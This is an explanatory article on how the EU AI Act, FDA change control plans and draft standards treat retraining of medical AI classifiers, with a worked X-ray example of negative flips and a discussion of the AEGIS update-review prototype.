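The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a provider makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a change does not count if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

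The Act does not specify how detailed that description must be. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* adds that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which manufacturers of medical AI must also follow. A manufacturer therefore has to analyse the same retraining under two different tests. According to Afdideh and colleagues, no EU instrument yet offers an equivalent of the FDA's plans.

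The requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15 on robustness, do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. Until then, a manufacturer that retrains a medical classifier in Europe is mainly subject to the existing medical device rules.

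### Models that keep learning

In online learning, the weights change while the model is in service, so earlier test results and certificates no longer apply after each change. EASA will not accept online learning "at this stage" and requires applicants to confirm that their system cannot do it. The FAA would require additional oversight of learning systems through runtime monitoring and continued safety evaluation.

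The medical rules are more permissive about retraining. Article 43(4) of the AI Act expressly covers systems that continue to learn after they reach the market, if the provider determined the changes in advance. An FDA plan can cover specified updates, but *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that it is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

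The draft ISO/IEC standard requires organisations to keep records of testing a continually learning network on both the old and the new data distribution, and the risk assessment determines how often they repeat the tests. Suppose a hospital installs a new X-ray machine and its classifier keeps learning from the new images. Accuracy rises from 85 to 93 per cent on the new machine but falls from 92 to 86 per cent on the old one. If nine in ten current images come from the new machine, overall accuracy still rises from 85.7 to 92.3 per cent, so a separate test on the old distribution is needed to reveal the loss.

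### A worked update

Suppose a manufacturer has an approved classifier that looks for lung tumours in chest X-rays. Its change control plan sets three limits, which a new version must meet on 10,000 reference patients (all figures are invented):

- Accuracy must be at least 92 per cent, the level of the approved version.
- Permitted levels of blur and noise may change the label of at most 3 per cent of images.
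- Negative flips may affect at most 1 per cent of all patients.

The manufacturer retrains the classifier on more data. Accuracy rises to 93.5 per cent, and blur and noise change 1.9 per cent of labels, down from 2.8 per cent. But the new version misclassifies 180 patients (1.8 per cent) whom the old version classified correctly. The update therefore fails, and the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

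A reviewer would first want to know who the 180 patients are:

| Patients | Number | Old version right | New version right | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, fixed machine | 900 | 770 | 840 | 85 | 15 |
| Tumour, portable machine | 100 | 80 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| No tumour, fixed machine | 8,000 | 7,450 | 7,590 | 220 | 80 |
| No tumour, portable machine | 1,000 | 900 | 880 | 20 | 40 |
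| All | 10,000 | 9,200 | 9,350 | 330 | 180 |

The new version finds 880 of the 1,000 tumours, 30 more than before. But on X-rays from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to leave their beds, it finds 40 per cent of tumours, down from 80. This drop doesn't show in the overall averages because only one tumour patient in ten had a portable X-ray.

The reviewer would also need to know how each error affects care. A false alarm may lead to an unnecessary scan, and a missed tumour may delay treatment, unless a radiologist reads every image. If the old version flagged a shadow on a patient's X-ray last year and the new one clears it on this year's X-ray, a doctor may think the patient has improved when only the software has changed. The reviewer should also check the reference diagnoses of the 180 patients, since some apparent negative flips may be errors in the labels.

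The manufacturer could follow Fibresolve's example and keep the old version for some patients. If the system sends portable X-rays to the old version and the rest to the new one, negative flips fall to 95, or 0.95 per cent, and accuracy rises to 94.1 per cent. The manufacturer would still need to measure the combined system's robustness and check that the plan permits such a system. It should also test the system on new patients, because it chose this remedy after seeing these results and 95 is close to the limit of 100.

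### How strict should the limits be?

Rejecting the update also harms patients. While the old version stays in service, it keeps making the 330 errors that the new one would correct, 90 of them missed tumours. A patient who is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 with a tumour is better off with the new version. A limit on negative flips is still less restrictive than a limit on churn, because it allows any number of corrections.

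Strict limits on negative flips may also be impossible to meet by ordinary retraining. Summers and Dinneen's networks, retrained with only the seed changed, disagreed on about one image in ten. If most of these disagreements involved one right and one wrong answer, negative flips would be around 4 or 5 per cent. Nearly every retrained version would then fail a 1 per cent limit, and the manufacturer would need ensembles or distillation. If those were too expensive, the manufacturer might stop updating the model and leave known errors in place.

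If the limits are loose, the original approval is weak evidence about the model now in use. Fibresolve's margin is 10 points, and a fall of that size from a sensitivity of 41 per cent would mean missing about a quarter of the patients whom version 1 identified. Small losses could also add up if a plan compared each version only with its predecessor. Five updates that each lost 2 points would leave the model 10 points worse, even though no single update looked serious.

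AEGIS, a prototype that automates such decisions, avoids this accumulation by comparing every version with the first. Afdideh and colleagues tested it by repeatedly retraining a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and scoring each version on the same 4,067 patients. Some of the later updates were artificial scenarios, and the thresholds were illustrative. The first version had a sensitivity of 72.3 per cent. The seventh update scored 70.2 per cent, which was above the absolute minimum, but AEGIS referred it to clinicians because sensitivity had fallen by more than the permitted 1.5 points from the first version.

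The other decisions show how hard it is to write good rules. AEGIS approved the eighth update at 69.7 per cent, which is difficult to reconcile with its referral of the seventh unless some further condition applied. It also approved the ninth. Its sensitivity had risen to 82.4 per cent, but its specificity had fallen from 93.3 per cent in the first version to 85.6 per cent. The share of patients without sepsis who received a false alarm had more than doubled, from 6.7 to 14.4 per cent, so at least 7.7 per cent of patients without sepsis were negative flips compared with the first version. The rules allowed this because they required a specificity of only 60 per cent.

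Separate limits for missed cases and false alarms, and for important groups of patients, would catch more of these problems than a single limit on all negative flips. Referring borderline versions to clinicians, as AEGIS does, avoids having to choose between automatic release and rejection. Under the FDA's rules, however, a version that misses its acceptance criteria needs a new submission, so manufacturers have a reason to propose loose criteria. A regulator could ask for the results of repeated training runs before agreeing to the plan. If ordinary retraining produces negative flips in 0.5 to 0.9 per cent of patients, a manufacturer would need a good explanation for proposing a limit of 5 per cent.
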